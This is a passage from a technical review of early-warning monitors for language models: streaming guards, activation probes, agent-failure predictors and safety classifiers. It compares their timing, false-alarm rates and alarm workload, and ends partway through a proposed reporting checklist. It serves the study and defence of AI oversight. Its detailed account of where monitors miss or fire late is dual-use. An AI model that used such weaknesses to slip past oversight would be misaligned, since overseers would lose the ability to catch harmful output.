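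Both guards were run on the same tests with the same alarm rule, two flags in a row, so the comparison is fair. StreamGuard caught somewhat more at about the same false-positive rate. But its 92.6% on-time rate is weak evidence that it can forecast harm. Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the annotated unsafe sentence, which is the first sentence in 91% of the responses. Those responses contain hardly any earlier text to forecast from, so the prompt or the harmful words themselves may have triggered the alarm.

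Kavumba and colleagues also trained versions of the guard on the lowest or the highest of the 16 scores. Training on the highest score teaches the guard to treat a prefix as dangerous if even one of its continuations is.

| Training target | On time | Missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 16 scores | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Average | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Highest of the 16 scores | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

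Moving from the lowest score to the average raised the rate of timely alarms by ten percentage points, while the false-positive rates differed by little more than the variation between training runs. The highest score added only 2.5 points over the average and raised the false-positive rate by 2.3 points. Once a guard catches most of the clear cases, further gains have to come from ambiguous prefixes, where more of the alarms are false.

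### Lowering the threshold

Operators can get earlier alarms from a detector without retraining it by lowering its threshold. *AERIC* (2026) reports results for two thresholds on the same probe, which combines three scores. The first estimates whether harm will begin within the next 16 tokens. The second measures signs that the response is supportive or cautious, which count against an alarm. The third measures how far the activations have moved from those for the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe responses. The researchers set the thresholds on a calibration set to limit false alarms on safe responses to 5% or 10%, and recorded the share of harmful responses that triggered an alarm within the first 16 tokens.

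| Monitored model | Safe responses flagged, 5% limit | Harmful responses flagged by token 16 | Safe responses flagged, 10% limit | Harmful responses flagged by token 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.8% | 76.6% | 10.0% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.8% | 68.0% | 9.5% | 78.9% |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the catch rate within 16 tokens was 68% to 77%. Raising the false-positive rate to 10% added only 11 to 13 percentage points. These results slightly overstate performance because the researchers measured them on the same data they had used to choose the thresholds.

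They then applied the thresholds for the 10% limit to 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and 584 from SocialHarmBench, instructing the models to answer without refusing. The probe fired within 64 tokens on 64.4% of the HarmBench requests with Qwen and 46.6% with Gemma. On SocialHarmBench, it fired within 64 tokens on 68.5% with Qwen and 73.6% with Gemma.

These percentages are not catch rates, because the researchers did not check whether the answers were harmful. A model may give a vague or useless answer to a dangerous request, and an alarm on that answer would be a false positive. The collections also contain no benign requests, so the false-positive rate on this kind of material is unknown. The 10% limit applies to the calibration data, which came from other sources.

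Between 74% and 93% of the alarms raised within 64 tokens came within the first 8, depending on the model and collection. Eight tokens seldom reveal much about an answer, and one of the probe's three scores uses a stored summary of the prompt. The probe may therefore have been reacting largely to the request, as Lenin and colleagues found with the early version of their guard. Such alarms can still be useful to an operator, but a check on the prompt could do the same job before the model starts writing.

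### Looking further ahead

A developer can also ask the detector to predict events that are further away. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, studied this with agents that fail at their tasks, which is a different problem from harmful behaviour but has the same structure. They trained a separate detector for each horizon $H$, the number of steps ahead it has to look. At step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps, the correct answer is yes if

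$$\text{the run fails and } T - t \le H.$$

With $H = 3$, the detector has to predict whether the run will fail within the next three steps, whereas with no limit on $H$ it has to predict from the first step whether the run will fail at all.

Huang and colleagues used four benchmarks: WebArena (tasks on websites), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks that require special skills) and TerminalBench (command-line work). They set every threshold for a nominal 10% false-alarm rate on successful runs. Lead is the share of the run remaining at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed runs counted as zero. Each cell of the table gives the false-alarm rate on test runs, the catch rate and the lead, in that order.

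| Benchmark | Horizon of 3 steps | Longest limited horizon | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 7.4%, 51.4%, 3.5% | 9 steps: 7.4%, 54.7%, 9.5% | 9.1%, 65.7%, 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 12.3%, 99.7%, 16.5% | 15 steps: 10.9%, 85.8%, 38.4% | 10.8%, 87.8%, 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 9.0%, 74.1%, 5.9% | 32 steps: 9.7%, 55.1%, 33.1% | 10.1%, 69.6%, 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 9.5%, 96.4%, 22.4% | 37 steps: 11.1%, 80.8%, 47.7% | 10.9%, 87.9%, 62.3% |

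On three of the benchmarks, moving from a horizon of 3 steps to the longest limited horizon lowered the catch rate by 14 to 19 percentage points. But lead time more than doubled on τ²-Bench and TerminalBench and rose more than fivefold on SkillsBench. Huang and colleagues explain that with a longer horizon, the detector has to flag positions far from the failure, which look much like positions in successful runs. The threshold then has to exclude more true cases to keep false positives within the budget. On WebArena, the catch rate instead rose slightly as the horizon grew. Its runs average only about nine steps, so even a horizon of 9 steps covers most of a typical run.

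The results for detectors with no limit are harder to explain, because these detectors warned earliest of all yet caught more failures on every benchmark than those with the longest limited horizon. One possible reason is that they learned which tasks agents usually fail. TerminalBench has 34,397 runs of only 89 tasks, and every task in the test data also appears in the training data. An alarm in the first steps of a task that agents usually fail is often right, but it doesn't show what went wrong in that run. Huang and colleagues have not tested the detectors on unfamiliar tasks, where this knowledge would not help.

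Lead time is measured to the end of the run, not to the fatal mistake, so the method suits operators who want to save computing time on hopeless runs better than those who want to prevent a particular action.

On τ²-Bench, the false-alarm rate on test runs exceeded the 10% target at every horizon and reached 13.1% at a horizon of 5 steps. This could happen even if the calibration was sound. The calibration and test sets each contained 718 successful runs, so chance alone would make the test rate vary around the target with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. All the horizons share these runs, so an unlucky split would affect every one of them.

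Huang and colleagues' simplest baseline, which looks for unusual combinations of tool calls, caught every failed TerminalBench run with a false-alarm rate of 6.9%. But it gave almost no warning, with an average lead of 4.2% of the run, or one or two steps in a run of average length.

### Waiting for more evidence

Requiring several flags in a row delays alarms but reduces false ones. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of the tokens in a benign response of 500 tokens. If the flags are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.3%. Requiring two in a row lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 4.8% but delays alarms by at least one token.

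Requiring consecutive flags is less effective when flags cluster, as real ones tend to. If the detector still flags 1% of tokens, but each flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another, about 92% of benign responses get at least one flag and about 71% get two in a row. An operator could require a longer streak, but each additional flag delays the alarm by at least one token. Long streaks allow a lower threshold, but De Negri and colleagues found that lowering it did not make the first alarms earlier.

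*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) examines one reason why false flags cluster in probes that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts discussing legitimate biology use many of the same terms as someone asking for a weapon, and streaming probes often fire on those terms. Earlier developers had trained such probes on plenty of benign technical text, but the false alarms persisted.

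He et al. attribute the problem largely to how developers train the probes. Each training label marks a whole exchange between user and model as harmful or harmless, so training has to combine thousands of token scores into one. The usual methods give most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few technical words can decide the result, and the probe learns to react to them.

He and colleagues average the scores over sliding windows of 16 tokens. During training, the score of an exchange is the average of its eight highest windows, so an isolated spike counts for less. The windows overlap, so all eight can come from a stretch of just 23 tokens. The method also penalises uneven scores in benign exchanges. They report that it raised the catch rate at a false-positive rate of 1% by 35.55% relative to strong streaming probes. The AUROC had little room to rise because the baseline was already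 at 97.40%.

He and colleagues compare catch rates and AUROC, neither of which includes the delay that smoothing causes. When the probe is in use, it takes the average of the last 16 token scores, $\bar z_t$, and smooths it again:

$$\hat z_t = 0.1\,\bar z_t + 0.9\,\hat z_{t-1}.$$

If the token scores jumped to a higher level and stayed there, the smoothed score would be halfway to that level after 16 tokens and 90% of the way after 31. This delay matters little in exchanges that average about 3,000 tokens, as theirs did, but a short harmful answer could be only 31 tokens long.

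*Circular Reasoning* (2026) accumulates evidence in another way to predict repetitive loops in models that reason at length before answering. Its detector keeps a running total (a cumulative sum) that grows while signs of a loop persist and shrinks when they fade, and it raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. On average, the alarm came more than 1,500 tokens, or 40 sentences, before the repetition started. A baseline caught slightly more loops, but its false-positive rate often exceeded 50%.

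An average lead of 1,500 tokens isn't directly comparable to the median of 172 that De Negri and colleagues measured on Apertus. Reasoning models also write much longer responses, which leaves room for longer leads and for more alarms by chance.

### Holding text back

Changing the threshold, the horizon or the alarm rule trades false alarms against warning time. The operator can avoid much of this trade-off by holding back output in a buffer, which makes users wait. In the example of 1,000 runs, a 100-token buffer would give the alarm at token 150 an effective lead of 150 tokens, the same as the alarm at token 50 has without a buffer. The false-positive rate would stay at 0.73%, but at 60 tokens a second, the text would begin about 1.7 seconds later for every user.

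The guard in *SentGuard* works with a buffer of about one sentence. It checks each sentence while the model writes the next, and the application shows only sentences that have passed. In the timing test, responses averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. Stopping the model for each check would have added 576 milliseconds per response. Running the checks in parallel added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because the guard finished each check before the next chunk was ready. Both delays are in addition to the wait for the first sentence.

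The guard flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences, and 7.41% of safe responses at any point, across five benchmarks. Both rates varied widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Unsafe responses flagged within one sentence | Within two sentences | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.3% | 83.5% | 7.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 96.4% | 98.3% | 15.2% |
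| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 83.5% | 88.7% | 4.5% |

(The fifth benchmark, StreamSafe, comes from the same project as the guard.) The guard was fastest on Safe-RLHF and also raised by far the most false alarms there. Its speed there may be partly because harm starts earlier in that dataset, so the four rows do not show a clean trade-off between speed and false alarms.

The sentence counts, like Li and colleagues' 18%, start at the beginning of the response, not at the onset. They therefore don't show whether the guard flagged the unsafe sentence itself, which it must do when the buffer is one sentence.

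*SentGuard* also reports that training on partial responses raised the share of unsafe WildGuardTest responses flagged within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%. The researchers argue that this is more than a threshold shift because the share flagged within four sentences rose as well, but a lower threshold would also raise both shares. The comparison doesn't include false-positive rates for the two versions, which are needed to tell whether the guard got better or simply flags responses more readily.

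### Predicting behaviour before the first token

The earliest warning comes before the model has written anything. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict how the whole response would turn out. In one test, the probes predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer a question or decline. Its instructions were to decline unanswerable questions in two datasets and malicious requests in the third, WildJailbreak.

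A probe made a prediction only when its confidence was above a threshold, which Ashok and May set on validation data so that at least 90% of such predictions were right. Otherwise, the model wrote its response as usual. The probes made a prediction for just over 15% of the questions in one dataset, 44% in another and 83% of the requests in WildJailbreak. More than 90% of these predictions were correct.

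Ashok and May require 90% accuracy and accept that their probes will therefore make no prediction in many cases. The probes can predict the outcome immediately when the prompt nearly determines it, as a plainly malicious request usually does, but they mostly have to abstain when the outcome depends on what the model writes along the way. The 90% covers both predictions that the model will answer and predictions that it will decline, so it is not a catch rate, and a probe could reach it while missing most cases of the rarer outcome.

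Other behaviour was harder to predict. The probes made predictions about whether the model would follow a required data format for more than 8% of cases in two datasets and for none in a third. They made predictions about whether the model would be confident in its answer for about 4% of cases. They could not predict whether an answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong, which Ashok and May attribute to the probes having no information that the model lacks. A similar limit may apply to harm that the model does not recognise as harm, such as a dangerous error in medical advice.

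Ashok and May also found that the probes did worse on prompts that led to longer responses, which may be because longer responses have more room to change course. But the correlation was only −0.061, so length explained less than half a percent of the variation in accuracy, and the type of behaviour mattered far more.

### Why the results cannot be ranked

Several of the published results look close enough to rank. The next table sets out what each one measured.

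| Study | Event | Timing result | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavumba and colleagues | unsafe response | 92.6% by the end of the unsafe sentence | 4.5%, on difficult benign responses from another dataset |
| *SentGuard* | unsafe response | 90.5% within two sentences of the start | 7.41%, average of five benchmarks |
| Huang and colleagues | failed task | 3.5% to 62.3% of the run left | nominal 10%, on successful runs |
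| *AERIC* | harmful request | 46.6% to 73.6% within 64 tokens of the start | at most 10% on calibration data, not measured on test requests |
| He and colleagues | harmful exchange | none | fixed at 1% |

The 92.6% and the 90.5% measure different things, so a single alarm can count toward one figure but not the other. If the harm begins in the sixth sentence and the alarm comes in the fifth, the alarm is on time by Kavumba and colleagues' measure but misses the two-sentence limit. If the harm begins in the first sentence and the alarm comes in the second, it is late by their measure but within the two-sentence limit.

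The false-positive rates differ in the same way. SentGuard's rate on Safe-RLHF is more than three times its rate on WildGuardTest, so a three-point gap between two studies could come entirely from the choice of benign responses. Rates can differ even on the same dataset. On XSTest responses, Kavumba and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 4.6% or 5.4% for Qwen Team's largest streaming guard, depending on its setting, while *SentGuard* reports 3.8% for the same guard. The alarm rules may explain the difference, since a guard that checks every token has more chances to fire than one that checks each sentence.

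Comparisons within one study are more reliable, but only if the detectors have the same false-positive rate. In *AERIC*, the new probe fired within 64 tokens on 64.4% of the HarmBench requests to Qwen3-8B, while a streaming guard from Qwen Team fired on 10.6%. The researchers set the probe's threshold to allow alarms on up to 10% of safe calibration responses, but ran the guard with its default settings. The probe may have caught far more harm, or it may have fired on many answers that the guard rightly let through. To find out which, someone would have to read the answers and run both detectors on benign requests.

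## From false-positive rate to daily alarm volume

In real use nearly every run is benign, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than there are harmful runs to catch. The number of false alarms an operator must handle each day depends on the traffic as well as the detector.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose a service handles a million runs a day at a base rate of 1 harmful run in 1,000, so 1,000 runs are harmful and 999,000 are benign. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful runs and fires on 5% of the benign ones raises 900 true alarms and 49,950 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that fall on harmful runs, is 900 out of 50,850, or 1.8%.

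For a base rate $\pi$, a catch rate $c$ and a false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The ratio of true to false alarms separates the detector's contribution from that of the traffic:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{c}{f} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

In the example, the detector contributes a factor of 18 and the traffic a factor of 1/999. Catching every harmful run would raise the detector's factor only to 20 and the precision to 2.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the detector's factor to 900 and the precision to 47%, with 999 false alarms a day. False alarms outnumber true ones whenever the false-positive rate $f$ is greater than about $\pi c$, which here is 0.09%.

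| Base rate | Precision at 5% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% |

Operators seldom know their base rate, and they cannot easily work it out from the number of alarms. If a share $a$ of all runs raises an alarm, the base rate is $\pi = (a-f)/(c-f)$. With 50,850 alarms in a million runs and a false-positive rate of 5%, this gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. But if the true false-positive rate is 4.9%, the same number of alarms implies a base rate of 0.22%. Reading a random sample of the alarms works better because it measures precision directly, although it can't show how many harmful runs the detector missed.

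*SentGuard* reports a catch rate of 90.5% and a false-positive rate of 7.41%. At those rates, the million runs would produce 905 true alarms and about 74,000 false ones, a precision of 1.2%. The 90.5% leaves out alarms after the second sentence, but even if the guard eventually caught all 1,000 harmful runs, its precision would be 1.3%.

The 7.41% false-positive rate may not hold on real traffic. At its rates on the four benchmarks from other projects, the guard would raise between about 45,000 and 152,000 false alarms a day. Everyday requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas would probably cause fewer false alarms than any of these benchmarks.

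### F1 on balanced test sets

Test sets often contain as many harmful runs as benign ones. Researchers then commonly report F1, which combines precision and catch rate into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{catch rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{catch rate}}.$$

F1 inherits precision's dependence on the base rate. The following table compares the two detectors from the example with one that flags every run.

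| Detector | F1, half of runs harmful | F1, 1 in 1,000 harmful | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 5% FPR | 0.92 | 0.03 | 49,950 |
| 90% caught, 0.1% FPR | 0.95 | 0.62 | 999 |
| Flags everything | 0.67 | 0.002 | 999,000 |

On the balanced set, the first two detectors look almost equally good, although one raises fifty times as many false alarms as the other. A detector that flags everything scores 0.67, which a reader could mistake for a mediocre but real ability to detect harm.

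*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark with this balanced design. It pairs action sequences for the same task, one ethical and one that serves a hidden unethical aim. A monitor reads only the steps before the first openly unethical one, so every correct alarm is an early warning. People scored an average F1 of 0.907. The smallest language model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.667 in all five subject areas. Flagging every sequence gives the same score, so the model almost certainly did that.

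When the monitors received only the first 40% of those steps, Gemma3-27B's average F1 fell from 0.839 to about 0.26, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B still scored at least 0.665 in every subject. By F1 alone, Qwen3-0.6B would seem to be a much better early-warning detector.

*PreAct-Bench* also recalculates precision for a base rate of 8%, an estimate of the share of malicious requests in real chatbot conversations. The ranking changes considerably at this base rate.

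| Model | Average F1 | Unethical sequences missed | Precision at an 8% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 14% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 31% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62% | 90% |

Gemma3-27B has the best F1 of the three, but about two thirds of its alarms would be false. By the benchmark's criteria, a monitor is informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical sequences and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven models in the benchmark's main comparison met both conditions.

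Even a base rate of 8% is probably too high for this purpose. The paper acknowledges that this is a rate of malicious requests, which it uses because it has no rate for misbehaviour by models. The table implies that Gemma3-27B flagged roughly 14% of the ethical sequences and gpt-oss-120B roughly 0.4%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, their precision would be about 0.6% and 9%. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms, but the benchmark has at most 1,000 ethical sequences, so its true false-positive rate could still be 0.3%. At that false-positive rate and the same base rate, false alarms would outnumber true ones by about four to one.

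Reporting more than F1 avoids much of this confusion. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for failures of AI agents, compares each detector's F1 with the F1 from flagging everything, which was between 0.57 and 0.76 on four of its six data sources. On one of them, the best detector scored no higher than this baseline. *ActBench* (2026), which tests agents on 300 matched pairs of cases, reports all four outcomes (caught, missed, false alarm and correctly silent) at one frozen threshold for each method. Readers can use those counts to recalculate precision for any base rate.

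### How many alarms an operator can handle

The acceptable number of alarms depends on what happens after each one. The next table shows the daily load in the example, assuming a human reviewer needs two minutes per alarm.

| Response to an alarm | At 5% FPR | At 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the answer | 49,950 benign runs interrupted | 999 benign runs interrupted |
| Send it to a reviewer | 1,695 hours of review | 63 hours of review |
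| Run a second automatic check | 5.1% of runs checked again | 0.2% of runs checked again |

The 1,695 hours would require about 212 people working eight-hour days. On average, each would read for almost two hours to find one harmful run. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, eight people could do the work, and nearly half of the alarms would be real.

An operator can also start with the number of reviewers and calculate the false-positive rate they can support. If they can read $K$ alarms a day and the service handles $N$ runs, then

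$$f \le \frac{K - \pi c N}{(1-\pi) N}.$$

Twenty reviewers can read 4,800 alarms in eight hours. Subtracting the 900 true alarms leaves room for 3,900 false ones, which allows a false-positive rate of 0.39%. If the operator keeps the detector with a 5% false-positive rate and the reviewers pick 4,800 of its alarms at random, they will find only about 85 of the 1,000 harmful runs, or 8.5%, even though the detector flags 90% of them. Reading the highest-scoring alarms first should raise that share if the scores still separate harmful runs from benign ones above the threshold.

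### Alarm counts in intensive care

Intensive-care researchers have to consider this workload because every patient is monitored around the clock. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019) describes a system, developed on records from a hospital in Bern, that predicts whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next eight hours. The system calculates a score every five minutes, so a patient whose score stays above the threshold could trigger twelve alarms an hour. To prevent this, the system stays silent for 30 minutes after each alarm, unless the patient's circulation fails and recovers in the meantime.

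The system caught 90.0% of circulatory failures, with 81.8% identified more than two hours ahead. An alarm in the last five minutes before a failure did not count as a catch. Hyland and colleagues estimate that a doctor who responded to every alarm would check each patient only once every two eight-hour shifts. That is about 0.06 checks per patient-hour, or about one check an hour in a ward with 16 patients. A rate per patient-hour, reported with the catch rate, lets the head of a ward judge whether the staff could keep up.

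The equivalent for a language model would be alarms per user. Someone who makes 20 benign requests a day would average one false alarm a day at a false-positive rate of 5%, and one every 50 days at 0.1%.

Hyland and colleagues also compared their model with a simple rule based on the latest values of three variables. The model had an AUROC of 94.0% and the rule 88.3%. The gap was wider for the area under the curve that plots precision against catch rate, which reflects how rare the failures are, with 46.7% for the model and 25.4% for the rule. The researchers also tested a smaller version of the model on American data, where 1.8% of time points preceded a failure, compared with 3.1% in Bern. They corrected for this difference before comparing precision, because the lower base rate alone would have made the model look worse.

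Too many alarms can also make people less attentive, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Hyland and colleagues note that it ranked seventh on a list of the ten greatest technology hazards in health care. The expert panel in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* warns that frequent alerts in intensive care, including false ones, may tire clinicians and impair care. Neither the ranking nor the panel's opinion measures how much more slowly or carelessly staff respond, so both are limited evidence.

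Low precision gives reviewers an incentive to stop paying attention. At a precision of 1.8%, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 98.2% of the time, but would miss every harmful run. Hospital warning systems have much higher precision than this. *MultiCardioNet*, a paper on predicting heart problems in intensive care, cites a review by Linnen and colleagues in which staff had to investigate 4.9 alerts for each true case with statistical models and 7.1 with older scoring systems. In the million-run example, reviewers would have to investigate 56.5 alarms for each true case at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 2.1 at 0.1%.

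### Adding a second check

An operator can reduce the reviewers' workload by sending every alarm to a slower, more accurate detector first. Suppose this second check confirms 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. Then 855 of the 900 true alarms remain, along with about 500 of the 49,950 false ones. Precision rises from 1.8% to 63%, and reviewing the remaining alarms takes 45 hours a day instead of 1,695. The overall catch rate falls from 90% to 85.5%, because a second check can only remove alarms.

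This calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent errors. If a medical question sets off the first detector because it mentions lethal doses, it may well set off the second too. If the second detector confirmed 10% of the first detector's false alarms instead of 1%, about 5,000 would remain and precision would be only 15%. The operator should measure the second detector's false-positive rate on benign runs that the first has flagged, because its rate on ordinary runs may be much lower.

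*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, compares a probe with two language-model classifiers, all trained to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This suggests that a second check should use different information from the first. But the paper measured the correlation on attempted attacks, so it is stronger evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms.

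A larger general-purpose model is not necessarily a good second check. In *SentGuard*'s tests, GPT-5.5 with no special training flagged 29.31% of the safe responses in Safe-RLHF at some point, almost twice as many as the much smaller guard.

A second check also uses up lead time. If it takes half a second and the model writes 60 tokens a second, 30 more tokens appear before the result. An alarm 40 tokens before the onset then leaves 10 tokens of warning, and an alarm 20 tokens before it comes too late. The operator can pause the model during the check, which causes less total delay than a buffer because it affects only the flagged runs, about 5% of the total in the example.

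The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini sends only uncertain cases to the second check. A prompt passes if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and raises an alarm immediately if the score is above an upper one. A language model classifies the prompts in between. The best version sent about 8% of prompts to the language model and made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. Sending more prompts to it made the results worse. These probes read prompts, but a detector for responses could use the same design without losing lead time in the clearest cases.

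### What developers report from real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system recorded its decisions but did not act on them. A probe monitored every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, close to the 5.1% in the example. For these exchanges, the system used a weighted combination of both detectors' scores as the final score. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million.

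This is a flag rate, not a false-positive rate, because some of the flagged queries may have been real attempts to get help with weapons. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. That is excellent compared with the rates on public benchmarks, but most of the flags could still have been false. If 1 query in 100,000 was harmful, a million queries would contain 10 harmful ones, and at least 490 of the 500 flags would be false. The paper gives neither the precision nor the catch rate on this traffic.

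Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier classifiers. They call both figures refusal rates, but *Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that reviews how developers screen traffic, describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals. The comparison also overstates the new design's improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier system flagged only 0.073% of production traffic, and an intermediate system that used one large classifier for everything flagged 0.038%, less than the final one. The final design's clearer gain is that it used 3.5% as much compute as the earlier system.

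The same experiments show how a rate can change between a test set and real use. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the earlier and intermediate systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. On production traffic, the earlier system flagged 0.073% and the intermediate system flagged 0.038%. Both rates fell, but on a different service they could have risen.

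Google's results for Gemini come from offline tests on stored prompts, including samples of user traffic, and Kramár and colleagues do not report how often the deployed probes fire. They put heavy weight on avoiding false alarms from ordinary prompts, which they call over-triggering. The probe they selected caught 91.4% of short attacks but still flagged 0.7% of short benign prompts. At these rates, it would raise about 7,000 false alarms and 914 true ones in a million prompts with 1,000 attacks, a precision of 12%.

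When these false alarms were weighted fifty times as heavily as missed attacks, instead of ten times, the same type of probe flagged 0.21% of the benign prompts and caught 83.3% of the attacks. On the million prompts, this change would remove about 4,900 false alarms but miss 81 more attacks, and precision would rise to 28%. An operator who relies on reviewers would probably accept that exchange, but one who can run a cheap second check might prefer to catch the 81 attacks.

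The false-positive rate for chemists may be far higher than these overall rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's earlier system, reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers generally had lower rates on such questions. If 1 in 1,000 benign runs were a GPQA-level chemistry question, false alarms on those runs would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate.

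## What to report and how to check a published claim

Most results published so far omit something an operator would need to know. Researchers in other fields dealt with the same problem earlier, and their reporting rules apply to language models with few changes.

### Seizure prediction

By the early 2000s, several research groups claimed that they could predict epileptic seizures at least 20 minutes ahead from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues (2003), in *The seizure prediction characteristic*, objected that most of them had tested their methods on a few short recordings from just before seizures. Such recordings are enough to measure a catch rate, but they include too little time without seizures to measure false alarms. Osorio and colleagues had proposed in 1998 that researchers report both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and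 Winterhalder and colleagues added two time limits.

The prediction horizon is the minimum time the patient or an implanted device needs between the alarm and the seizure to act. The occurrence period follows the horizon, and an alarm is correct if a seizure begins during this period. With a horizon of 5 seconds and an occurrence period of 30 minutes, an alarm at noon is correct if a seizure begins between 12:00:05 and 12:30:05. Sensitivity is the share of seizures with a correct alarm, and the false prediction rate is the number of false alarms per hour of recording away from seizures.

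For a language model, the horizon corresponds to the required lead. The occurrence period limits how early an alarm can come and still count, much like De Negri and colleagues' 256-token window.

The time limits also make it possible to calculate what chance would achieve. If a method raises false alarms at a rate $f$ per hour and the occurrence period lasts $W$ hours, random alarms catch a share

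$$1 - e^{-fW}$$

of seizures, and alarms at regular intervals catch a share $fW$, up to 100%. With one false alarm per hour and an occurrence period of 50 minutes, these are 57% and 83%. A method that caught 80% of seizures under those conditions would do worse than a timer.

Winterhalder and colleagues applied their measure to a published method, using 582 hours of recordings from 21 patients with 88 seizures. They set the horizon at 5 seconds and the occurrence period at 30 minutes. When they allowed between 1 and 3.6 false alarms a day, the method caught 21% to 42% of the seizures. Random alarms would have caught 2% to 7%, so the method did better than chance but still missed more than half of the seizures. At one false alarm an hour, it caught nearly all of them. That result is much less impressive than it seems, partly because the method cannot raise another false alarm for half an hour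 after each alarm.

Even a method that caught every seizure could be unusable. Patients with drug-resistant epilepsy have about three seizures a month under normal conditions, so at 3.6 false alarms a day, 97% of their alarms would be false. Schelter et al. later also estimated the "false warning time", the share of time a patient spends waiting for a seizure that never comes.

### Catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate

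Security researchers follow a simpler convention of comparing attacks by their true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. De Negri et al. cite Carlini et al. (2022) on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a model's training data included a particular example. An attack that identifies a few examples with near certainty is a serious threat, but its AUROC may not reveal this. He et al. followed the same convention when they compared probes for weapons-related requests by their true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

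Fixing the false-positive rate makes detectors comparable, but it doesn't measure how early they warn. The fixed rate may also be far above what an operator can accept. And if researchers use the test runs to find the threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate, they measure the catch rate at a threshold that nobody could have chosen in advance. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), a study of low blood pressure during surgery, avoids this by choosing its alarm rules on validation data. It then plots the catch rate against the rate of unmatched alerts that those rules produced on test data.

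### Alarms near an uncertain onset

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to judge the timing of alarms when nobody knows exactly when a patient's condition changed. Reviewers assess the patient's record as it stood at set points in time, using only what was available at each. They do not know the outcome or the model's output, and the records include patients who stayed well. To prevent hindsight bias, reviewers lock each judgement before they see the next part of the record, or different reviewers judge different points.

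The change then became recognisable somewhere between the last "no" and the first "yes". An alarm at or before the last "no" is a prediction. An alarm between the two has uncertain timing, and Yang and colleagues would report it separately instead of calling it false. An alarm after the first "yes" is a detection, and is still useful if it comes before the clinicians' first recorded sign of concern, such as an order for a test. The proposal comes from a viewpoint article without data, so the effort it requires and its reliability are unknown.

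Testers could use the same method on text by showing readers a response up to token 260, then 280, then 300. If the readers first see harm at 300, the onset lies between tokens 281 and 300. An alarm at token 270 then has a lead of 11 to 30 tokens, and an alarm at token 290 may be early or late. Reporting these ranges is more honest than reporting a single onset token that is accurate only to within a sentence.

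### A minimum report

A claim about early warning should come with eight items. The list overlaps with PREWARN and with Gao's eight-field contract, which developers complete before testing.

1. The behaviour and the rule for marking its onset. Marking every onset 30 tokens later adds 30 tokens to every lead.
2. The unit of a false alarm and the source of the benign runs. A rate of 1% per token can mean about one false alarm in every response, and a rate on everyday requests may be far too low for chemists.
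3. How the testers fixed the threshold, and on which runs. A threshold chosen after the test makes the results look better than they will be in use.
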